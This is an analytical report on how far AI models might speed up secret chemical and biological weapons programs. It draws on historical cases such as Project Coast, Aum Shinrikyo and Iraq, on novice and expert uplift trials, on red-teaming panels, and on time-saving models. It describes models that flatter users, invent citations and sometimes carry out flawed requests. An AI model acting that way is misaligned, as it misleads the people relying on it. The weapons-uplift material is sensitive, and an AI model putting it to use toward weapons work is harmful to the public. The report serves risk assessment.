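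The weakness of South Africa's program was poor supervision. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, led it and reported to a military management committee. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) draws on evidence from his criminal trial, and its publisher, a UN research institute, presents it as a warning about programs without adequate supervision. A South African court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002, including murder and fraud, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that Basson used his position for personal gain remains in dispute.

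Secrecy makes this kind of problem likely no matter who is in charge. Ordinary research has outside reviewers, auditors and rivals who want to prove it wrong. A committee that cannot show a program's results to outside scientists has to rely on the man it is supervising. Iraq had similar trouble. UNMOVIC thought some reports from the country's main chemical complex exaggerated or misrepresented what the staff had achieved.

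### Aum Shinrikyo

Money and degrees were not enough for Aum Shinrikyo to do better than Project Coast. Aum reportedly spent twice as much on unconventional weapons, and it had graduates, land and its own buildings. As a registered religion in Japan, it also had some protection from the police.

Yet according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the cult spent six years on biological weapons and failed at every stage. She classes the staff as novices, meaning they had a general education in the field but no practical expertise. She uses the word more broadly than usual, since the lead biologist had done graduate work in virology. But graduate work in virology does not provide experience in other parts of biology, and the cult had nobody who had worked on biological weapons before and could teach the others.

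The cult was also badly run. Its leaders chose people for loyalty, set goals that scientists could not meet and pressed them to skip steps. They punished failure harshly, so staff reported false results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same faults in the Iraqi and Soviet programs, so bad management alone does not explain why states get further than terrorist groups.

Aum, like Iraq, had more success with chemical weapons. It released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands. But its secret had begun to come out before the second attack, when a newspaper reported on New Year's Day 1995 that investigators had found chemical traces near the cult's compound. The cult got rid of its stock and stopped work at its plant, then hurriedly made a new batch of poor quality for the subway attack. The police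 raided its buildings two days after that attack.

A state can survive this sort of exposure. When foreigners learned what Iraq's chemical complex was for, Iraq faced trade controls but kept producing. Its first biological program failed in 1978, but seven years later it started another, which got laboratories and officers who knew about weapons from the chemical program. An established program has staff who have learned from earlier failures and a government that lets them keep working. Aum had bought equipment and recruited graduates, but it was still making beginners' mistakes when the police arrived.

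### What a private AI adviser could change

None of these programs had modern AI, so any estimate of what it would have done for them is inference. Suppose each had run a capable model on its own computers.

An AI model would have made consulting outsiders less necessary. The two Iraqis who went to Britain in 1988 could have asked it about everything the scientists at the conference had published, without making the trip or risking suspicion. It would have helped them less if they wanted knowledge the British scientists had never written down. Iraq also claimed that it could find no open literature or ready-made expertise for much of what it needed. A model might have put together scattered sources the Iraqis had missed.

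A model could also have covered some missing specialties, but weapons programs don't always lack scientific knowledge. In Iraq's missile projects, UNMOVIC found plenty of highly qualified experts but a shortage of skilled welders, metalworkers and lathe operators, which led to extremely poor quality control. A model that could answer any question an engineer asked would have added to the expertise those projects already had.

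A second opinion may be the most valuable thing a model could offer a secret program. The committee that supervised Basson could have asked a model whether his claims were plausible, without letting another scientist into the secret. An Iraqi official could have asked whether it made sense to build a weapon that might take decades to harm anyone. This only works if leaders want to hear the answer. In January 1991, according to Smithson, Kamel told Saddam that one way of delivering the biological weapons would be a thousand times more effective. Saddam overruled him and insisted on using every method available, on the reasonable grounds that the enemy would intercept the missiles and at least one plane would crash.

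Paperwork burdens a small program more than a large one because its scientists have to do much of it themselves. In a hypothetical program, ten scientists each spend a fifth of their time on reports, translations and budgets. If AI halved that time, the program would gain the equivalent of one full-time scientist without anyone new learning the secret.

AI advice would help much less with the physical side of a program. A plant would still take up land and need guards, and the isolation and defenses of Iraq's biological plant helped make inspectors suspicious on their first visit. Suppliers would still have needed export licenses. A model might allow fewer outdoor tests, but each remaining test could attract attention.

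An AI adviser also couldn't do much to prevent leaks. Kamel, the defector who did Iraq the most damage, ran the biological program and would have known about it however small it was. An AI adviser could even make a leak more damaging. UN inspectors found documents to be one of their most reliable sources, and in 2003 a search of computers at an Iraqi site turned up important purchasing files. The inspectors might have learned even more from a record of every question the scientists had asked a model.

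If AI does make secrecy less of a hindrance, it could also change governments' choices. Iraq risked exposure to get chemical weapons quickly, but accepted slower progress on biological weapons to keep them hidden. A government that could get good advice without asking anyone might find a secret program more attractive. There could then be more secret programs, even if each still struggled with testing and equipment.

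Most of the problems that AI could reduce come from missing knowledge, so it should most help programs that already have buildings, equipment and protection from the police, which are usually state programs. Aum Shinrikyo is the main exception among these cases, because it had money, buildings and several years to work, but its biological effort suffered from a lack of competent guidance. Of the three, it might have gained the most new ability from a good adviser. Its leaders would still have had to follow the advice, and it would still have had to hide the plant from the police.

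## What tests with novices and with trained scientists have found

Because researchers can't rerun a real weapons program such as Aum Shinrikyo's with AI help, they have had students and trained scientists use AI models to do harmless laboratory work, answer difficult questions or write plans. The tests with novices are larger and have better comparison groups. The tests with trained scientists involve people more like the staff of a state program, but most are very small.

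### Novices in a laboratory

The research organization Active Site ran a laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 77 of them, chosen at random, could use AI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

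Participants each worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together modeled the work of making a virus. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

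The main question was how many people would complete all three tasks in the core sequence. Four people with AI did, and five without it.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed one particular core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed that task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. That comparison leaves out 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the other, so dropouts probably didn't distort it much. But the researchers made many comparisons, and a few of those would look significant by chance. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner.

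The AI group did make more progress within the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may have helped somewhat or not at all.

The trial's designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were so low that a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI did not help.

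The result makes a very large effect unlikely. A standard calculation from the two counts gives a 95% range from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Righetti, who also co-authored this trial, assumed a 10-point gain in his estimate of bioterrorism risk, and the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of that. But the people in this trial had eight weeks instead of the three months in his estimate, and most had not yet graduated.

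The trial was easier than a real attacker's work in some ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants worked only four hours a day and could not study at home.

The researchers also checked whether participants with more biology experience gained more from AI. They found no sign of this in the one task with enough successes to analyze. This is only weak evidence against the view that expertise makes AI more useful, because the participants were all novices whose experience varied little.

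### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten had no technical background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one programming task each, with or without AI.

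AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. Even with AI, the novices got more than four in five answers wrong, partly because many questions had several correct options and a person had to find all of them.

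Experts without AI had also answered four of the eight sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On one set, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

An earlier trial by Anthropic found a large effect on written plans. In 2025 the company gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and people with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio between these scores was 2.53, slightly below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set for stronger safeguards. People with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%.

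Every participant made at least one critical error, so a score of 63% measures how much of a good plan was there, not the chance that the plan would have worked. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has since released several more capable models.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

The laboratory and written tests probably gave different results because laboratory tests require people to carry out the work as well as know what to do. Newer models cannot explain the difference, because the Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues both used models from about mid-2025.

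In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how a skilled person moves or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to learn from text. As the weeks went by, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Mistakes also set people back more in a laboratory than on a written test, because choosing the wrong material can waste days. AI users in the trial submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other participants, but they asked for the right ones only about as often, because the models frequently gave them incorrect information.

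People in a laboratory also have to notice and describe a problem themselves, whereas in a test question the problem is given to them. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users at the task the researchers analyzed. All participants had received four hours of training in how to use AI, which may not have been enough.

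Some of AI's benefit on written tasks may come from finding information. For one set of problems, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the most important scientific paper in advance. The group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%, which is not a meaningful difference. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If it is right, AI may help people less when they already have the right documents, as the staff of an established program often would.

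The two results may also be closer than they look. AI made correct answers about three and a half times as common on the computer-based tasks, and the laboratory trial's results do not rule out that AI more than doubled success on a typical laboratory task. Both studies are more than a year old, and a new laboratory trial might find a larger effect because models now make fewer mistakes and people have had more practice using them.

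### What expert panels reported

Specialists usually test a model by red teaming, in which they try to get dangerous help from it and then judge how useful that help was. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the results for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The experts generally agreed that the model made research faster and broader, because it could summarize the literature and produce many ideas quickly. But it did not consistently offer ideas that went beyond published work. It also flattered users, invented citations and had trouble telling good ideas from implausible ones.

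Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help well-resourced groups develop new weapons. The company was less sure about known weapons, partly because experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

For later models, Anthropic also published the experts' ratings. They used this scale:

- 0: no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search.
- 1: like a junior specialist with a year or two of experience.
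- 2: saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields.
- 3: like consulting a knowledgeable specialist.
- 4: like a world-leading expert, with insights that few people could provide.

More than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners. They gave it a median rating of 2, according to its *System Card* (2026). Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

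The experts were more impressed by the next model, Claude Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, reports that two biologists considered it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. Several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant.

In September, Anthropic reported that the biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median rating of 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Two of the three chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, and the third gave it a 0.

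The biologists' ratings therefore hardly changed between April and September, although Anthropic says its models became more capable over that time. The extra capability may have been of little use to experts. But the scale is also coarse, with no step between saving an expert time and replacing a consultant, and the panels' membership varied. Another problem is that Anthropic, as it wrote in April, measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so an expert has to remember or imagine how the work would have gone without three years of progress in AI.

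The experts' comments give some support to both main views about who gains most. Several people who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas the user knew least about. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field. The testers of Mythos 5 found that it helped users more if they had more expertise.

Both observations can be true, and together they fit Chan and colleagues' proposal that people with moderate expertise may gain the most new ability.

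All the panels criticized the models' judgment. Mythos 5 tended to offer optimistic plans and revised them only after the experts pressed it repeatedly. It gave different estimates of the same quantity, and sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. It also tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced original ideas and kept proposing the same design however the experts phrased their requests.

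Anthropic expects that better software and prompting could fix some of these problems, such as invented citations. A state program could pay engineers to do this, but most novices could not. Weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment are harder to fix, and they were Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts.

### Trials with scientists outside their specialty

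A trial can compare what people produce, whereas red teaming relies on experts' opinions of how much a model helped. Anthropic ran several small trials in 2026 with trained scientists who had no background in weapons.

| Trial | People with AI | Comparison group | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written laboratory protocol, Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with PhDs | 6 people with only the internet | Better protocols with AI, but none complete |
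| Complete plan, Mythos Preview | 10 biologists with PhDs | None reported | No plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Chemists' trial, Mythos 5 | 7 chemists with PhDs | 3 chemists with only the internet | Moderate uplift |
| Team trial, Mythos 5 | 5 teams of three | None reported | Moderate to high uplift, but critical gaps in every plan |

In the protocol trial, participants had 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and the best protocol contained two.

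Progress between models was uneven. Users of Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5. (Anthropic's February report lists 5.6 as the result for Opus 4.6, but its April system card attributes it to Opus 4.5.) The Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. The extra day could explain the difference, but so could chance, since each group had only about ten people.

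Mythos Preview wrote the protocol five times without human help and made 4.0 critical errors on average, so the biologists who used it did no better, on average, than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues often found the same with novices. A doctorate in a neighboring field may not be enough to catch critical errors in a written protocol. In a laboratory, a trained team might discover them when the work failed.

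The ten biologists who wrote complete plans with Mythos Preview did worse than the expert panel. Graders found technical gaps even in the best of their plans, while the experts could consistently produce plans that they judged largely feasible. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have, but acknowledged that experts can work out credible plans in any case. The comparison shows that expertise matters, but measuring how much the model added would require a group of experts without AI.

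The chemists' trial included a comparison group, but it had only three people. If AI made no difference, all seven chemists with AI would outperform all three without it in one of every 120 such trials. A trial this small can therefore detect a large, consistent advantage, but it cannot measure the size of that advantage well, because one unusually weak chemist among the three would greatly change their average. The chemists' plans looked plausible on paper but had practical problems that Mythos 5 could not solve.

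Each team in the team trial had a biologist with a PhD, a person with operational experience and a skilled AI user. This makes the trial the closest of the four to a small weapons program, where people with different skills work together. But the teams themselves reported how much the model had helped, and people can be wrong about that. In the Active Site trial, for example, AI users lowered their opinion of how much AI helped them over six weeks.

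### The crop-disease exercise

Anthropic ran a defensive exercise with Mythos 5 in which six biologists with PhDs tried to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each worked with a specialist in using AI models. Three were specialists in plant disease, two of them among the world's leading experts on closely related problems. The other three were general microbiologists.

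Each two-person team had 16 hours, and independent experts graded its strategy and research plan. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

Anthropic concluded that access to Mythos 5 seemed to have canceled out the specialists' advantage. It considered the exercise its strongest piece of evidence that the model might be able to replace rare experts.

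If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that generalists with AI are better than specialists with AI. It is better evidence that the specialists no longer had a large advantage, since world-leading experts who did would probably not have lost to two teams of generalists.

But nobody knows how large the specialists' lead would have been without AI, because no team worked without it. The specialists may also have had less to gain from a model, or trusted it less. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to AI tended to score better on their tests. If the same was true here, generalists might have done well partly because they deferred to the model more. Differences between the AI specialists on each team could also have affected the ranking.

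The time saved is even less certain. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the work would have taken 72.5 days without AI, as the graders estimated, the teams worked about 36 times as fast. If the graders meant one person's working days, the figure is about 18, because each team had two people. Both figures depend on a guess, because the graders did not see anyone do the work without AI. Expert guesses can be far off. Before the Active Site trial, subject experts and professional forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share.

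Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they could not have completed the task without the model.

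The Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that AI let generalists close most of the expertise gap with specialists. Specialists kept a modest advantage because they could spot small technical problems. In one case they noticed a trade-off that was missing from the model's output.

The gap between generalists and specialists was small in both exercises, though the second did not confirm that generalists can beat specialists. This is fairly good evidence that a recent model can replace much of a specialist's contribution to a written plan, at least when the user already has a doctorate in a related field. It does not show that someone without such a background could do the same. The teams only wrote plans, so the exercises also do not show how much sooner a finished product would be ready.

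### How far to trust the expert results

The biggest weakness of the expert tests is that nobody carried out the plans. Anthropic says it could not check in a laboratory whether the designs made with Mythos 5 would work. The novice trials show how much this can matter, since they found large gains on paper but small and uncertain gains in practice.

The gap may be smaller for trained scientists. They could correct a flawed plan as they worked, so a plan that graders rejected might still have been useful to them. But an error that nobody catches could mislead even a good team for months. Without laboratory trials of experts, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

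Small panels add to the uncertainty. If two chemists find a model as good as a knowledgeable specialist and a third finds it useless, a fourth opinion could change the overall impression considerably. The chemists may also have asked for different things, or one may have been better at using AI.

The outside reviewers agreed, from the published evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace rare experts, but they criticized Anthropic for depending on a few experts. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the human tests, and warned that such tests could become impractical as models improve. They also criticized the company for not asking an independent group to check its assessment of chemical and biological risks before the release.

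The reviewers suspected that one automated test might underestimate the model. In that test, Anthropic compared its models with 57 skilled people on a computer-based design problem. The reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model, measured by cost. The model might have scored higher with a larger computing budget, which a state could afford more easily than most terrorist groups could.

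Outsiders have done some of the testing. Several external groups, including government organizations, tested Mythos Preview for chemical and biological risks, among others. For an earlier model, Anthropic lists red teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Deloitte also ran a panel that tested Mythos 5 and reached much the same conclusions as Anthropic's own experts. But Anthropic sells the models, chose most of the tests described here, and decided what to publish about them. That is a reason to want independent replication, even though many of its findings are unflattering to its products or suggest that they are dangerous.

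Most of the tests with people used models without their usual safeguards, so they measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. The results are therefore more relevant to a government that has its own model, or has stolen one, than to a novice with a normal subscription.

The trained scientists in these tests also differ from the staff of an established program. Most were civilians with no experience of weapons work, which makes them more like a new program's first recruits. People who have done such work for years might gain less new ability from a model than the people Anthropic tested, and might waste less time on its mistakes.

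## Whether faster research tasks shorten a whole program

Even if AI makes planning 36 times as fast, as the higher estimate from the crop-disease exercise implies, a weapons program still has to build a plant, train its staff and wait for test results. How much sooner it finishes depends mostly on how much of its time planning would have taken without AI.

### The time formula

Let f be the share of a program's time that AI speeds up, and let s be how many times as fast that work becomes. Then:

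new time = old time × [(1 − f) + f/s]

The term 1 − f is the time spent on work AI does not affect, and f/s is the time still needed for the work it speeds up. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a computation.

The table applies it to an imaginary ten-year program. The shares are invented.

| Share AI speeds up (f) | New time if s = 36 | Saving if s = 36 | Saving if s = 18 | Saving if s = 2 |
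|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 years | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 40% | 6.1 years | 39% | 38% | 20% |

The time AI saves depends much more on the share of the program spent on planning than on whether AI makes planning 18 or 36 times as fast, which changes the saving by only about 1 percentage point. At 36 times the speed, four years of planning takes about six weeks, so even an infinitely fast model could save only another six weeks.

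The share is hard to measure because it has to be a share of the time that holds the program up, not of the hours people work. Suppose a storage trial takes a year, and the staff spend six months of it writing up the previous trial. If AI lets them finish the report in a week, the program still has to wait for the storage trial to end.

Some evidence on working hours comes from civilian research. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), scientists who fully used current AI could hand over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new research project, with a median of 38%. That is close to the invented 40%. But these hours presumably exclude time spent waiting for experiments, so AI could shorten a whole laboratory project by a much smaller percentage.

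### Fewer rounds of testing

AI could also shorten a program by reducing the number of development rounds, even if each round takes as long as before. Development usually goes in rounds, in which a team chooses a design, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one. If better choices cut a hypothetical program from ten one-year rounds to seven, it would finish three years sooner.

A program can save time both by finishing desk work faster and by needing fewer rounds of testing. Suppose it spends one year on desk work and nine years on ten rounds of testing. Making the desk work 36 times as fast saves almost a year. Knowing better what to test, and so cutting the rounds to seven, saves 2.7 years, nearly three times as much.

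Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a case in which AI might have saved years this way. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI research agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with his team's answer ranked first.

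This result is impressive, but Google DeepMind chose the example, and one success doesn't show how often the top-ranked explanation is right. The team would still have needed experiments to confirm that explanation. The time saved by testing the right idea early would depend on how much of the decade the team spent on wrong ones.

Bad advice can lengthen a program. A team that follows a plausible but wrong suggestion may lose one round when the suggestion fails and another finding out why. If a good suggestion saves one round and a bad one adds two, AI shortens the program only when more than two-thirds of the suggestions the team follows are good.

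OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 could invent plausible mechanisms and follow unproductive lines of reasoning if nobody corrected it. The experts who tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, a much newer model, in 2026 still found it too optimistic and too prone to suggesting complicated designs. An established program has experienced staff who can reject some of this advice before anyone tests it. A new group would more often discover that the advice was bad through a failed round of testing.

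### Time saved in civilian science

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. A ten-year program that saved the same share of staff time would finish up to 21 months early, but only if its length depended entirely on staff hours.

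Most of the scientists put the saved time into more research, but many of their laboratories have not kept up. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

If AI mostly speeds up desk work, one would expect a growing backlog of untested ideas. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will still test ten if AI raises the number of ideas from ten to twenty. It benefits only if AI also helps it choose better ideas to test. The survey does not measure whether scientists now need fewer experiments to reach a result, but the backlogs suggest that many of them cannot yet tell which ideas to drop without testing them.

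Checking AI output also takes up some of the time AI saves. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall adds that a mathematical proof can be checked against formal rules, whereas a prediction about a protein needs a laboratory test.

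These figures depend on scientists' self-reports. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found it hard to get accurate answers to similar surveys.

A second survey, Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), covered academic scientists in an OpenAI program that gives them access to ChatGPT. Respondents estimated that their work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). That is a saving of 47%, whereas seven hours in a 40-hour week would be 17.5%. The respondents had applied for extra access to ChatGPT, so they probably rely on it more than most scientists do.

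The same survey asked 250 scientists to imagine a discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of these, 72% expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years, and 22% by seven years or more. These figures are expert forecasts, not measurements of time saved.

Reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, and requests to carry out research from start to finish account for 0.4%. Liao and colleagues warn that gains in some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

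### From code to finished software

Software provides better evidence because researchers can count both the work and the finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three kinds of tool they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

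| What the developer produces | With AI, as a multiple of the amount without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If the releases are comparable, each took about 23% less time. The time formula gives the same saving if AI makes 36% of the work 2.8 times as fast.

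Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after someone has written the code, such as reviewing changes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can replace this human effort. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra human effort, while above one, enough code could make up for any shortage of effort. Their estimate is 0.25, so even unlimited code would produce only a limited gain.

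In a simplified version of their model, there is only one later stage, and code and human effort start out equally important to it. With an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. A different starting balance would change this limit but not remove it.

Developers released more apps in four large online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. A weapons program could have the same problem if AI gave it many new designs but none that worked better.

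The study is limited because developers chose when to adopt AI and because a count of releases doesn't measure improvements in quality. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their figures may not apply outside software. AI tools are still improving, and later versions may need less human review.

### Research at AI companies

AI companies' own research should be easier to speed up than most science, because much of the work is code and the experiments run on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often its AI agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

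The coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the improvement could come from people choosing tasks better.

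None of these figures measures how much sooner OpenAI finishes a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, said that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use. A failure at any step can delay the whole process, and the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort. Computing power also limits progress.

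According to the September report, several OpenAI teams also used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements. OpenAI's staff report that AI agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. If that explains the decline, AI might also save time for weapons scientists who can't consult their colleagues because of secrecy.

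Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up a whole research effort. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes what used to be a year's progress in a little over six months. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

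Doubling the rate of model improvement would be a much larger gain than the 30% rise in software releases, but the estimate is less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR based its estimate on well-specified tasks and had no comparison group without AI. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

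If METR is right, the reason may be that AI can help with nearly every stage of AI research, including the experiments, so the share of work it speeds up in the time formula is large. An AI company can also run more experiments at once by buying more computers. A weapons program can buy more laboratories, but it cannot use faster computers to shorten a year-long storage trial.

### Drug development

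Drug development resembles weapons work more closely than software development does, because a drug company has to make a physical product, scale up its production and show that it works. A drug commonly takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval. Hall reports that AI has sped up mathematics far more than it has drug discovery or experimental biology.

Solid evidence on how AI affects total development time is still years away. A drug that a company began developing with 2024 AI models would usually still be years from approval, so researchers have few complete projects to compare, and most of the evidence so far concerns the early stages.

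Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and Co-Scientist, another AI system, did in hours what would normally take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. Saving three months on a twelve-year drug project shortens it by about 2%. AI would save much more time if it picked a candidate that succeeded where the team's own choice would have failed after years of trials. Nobody will know how often that happens until the trials are over.

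One study that seemed to show large gains from AI in a physical laboratory is unreliable. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted the paper, on AI in materials research, in 2024. MIT later said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). People still cite the paper, so readers need to check whether claims about AI's effect on laboratory work rely on it.

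### How a weapons program differs

A weapons program can skip some of the slowest parts of drug development because it doesn't need a regulator's approval or have to show that its product is safe. How much testing remains depends on what the government wants. A small program that makes assassination weapons needs less testing, so desk work could take up a large share of its time. A program that wants a reliable weapon for its army has to do much more production and testing, so AI would shorten it by a smaller percentage.

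A secret weapons program gets few test results, unlike a software company, which can release a product, learn from its users and correct it the next day. An outdoor test may also reveal what the program is doing. Cutting three out of ten rounds of testing would therefore reduce the risk of exposure as well as save time.

But the lack of published test results also makes good advice harder to get. AI models learn mostly from published work, and governments do not publish their weapons tests. A model may therefore have little information on the questions that matter most to a program, and be more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer. An established program could give a model its own test records, which a new program or a terrorist group would not have.

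Some delays have nothing to do with research. The Soviet program went seventeen years without its island test site, and better planning would not have brought it back sooner. A program may also wait for a budget, a building or a decision from a leader with other priorities.

Most scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues used the time they saved to do more research, and a government might likewise pursue a harder goal instead of finishing early. A comparison of finishing dates would then not show what AI had contributed.

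Saving time also matters more to some actors than to others. A state that needs an extra year can usually pay for it. A terrorist group that the police will find within two years gets nothing from a three-year project, so saving a year could decide whether it succeeds. However, the formula assumes that the project would eventually succeed without AI. Faster planning does not help a group whose laboratory work would never succeed.

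### What automated laboratories could change

AI would affect a larger share of a program if it could run experiments as well as plan them. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the physical work, and an AI model may choose the next experiment based on the results of the last. Chan and colleagues write that such laboratories can partly automate the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning.

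The time formula works for several kinds of task at once, if each has its own share of the total time and its own speed-up. Suppose a ten-year program spends one year on desk work, three on laboratory experiments, and six on production, storage trials and outdoor tests.

| Kind of work | Without AI | With AI at the desk | With AI and laboratory robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work, 36 times as fast | 1 year | 0.03 years | 0.03 years |
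| Laboratory experiments, twice as fast with robots | 3 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Production, storage trials and outdoor tests | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Total | 10 years | 9.0 years | 7.5 years |

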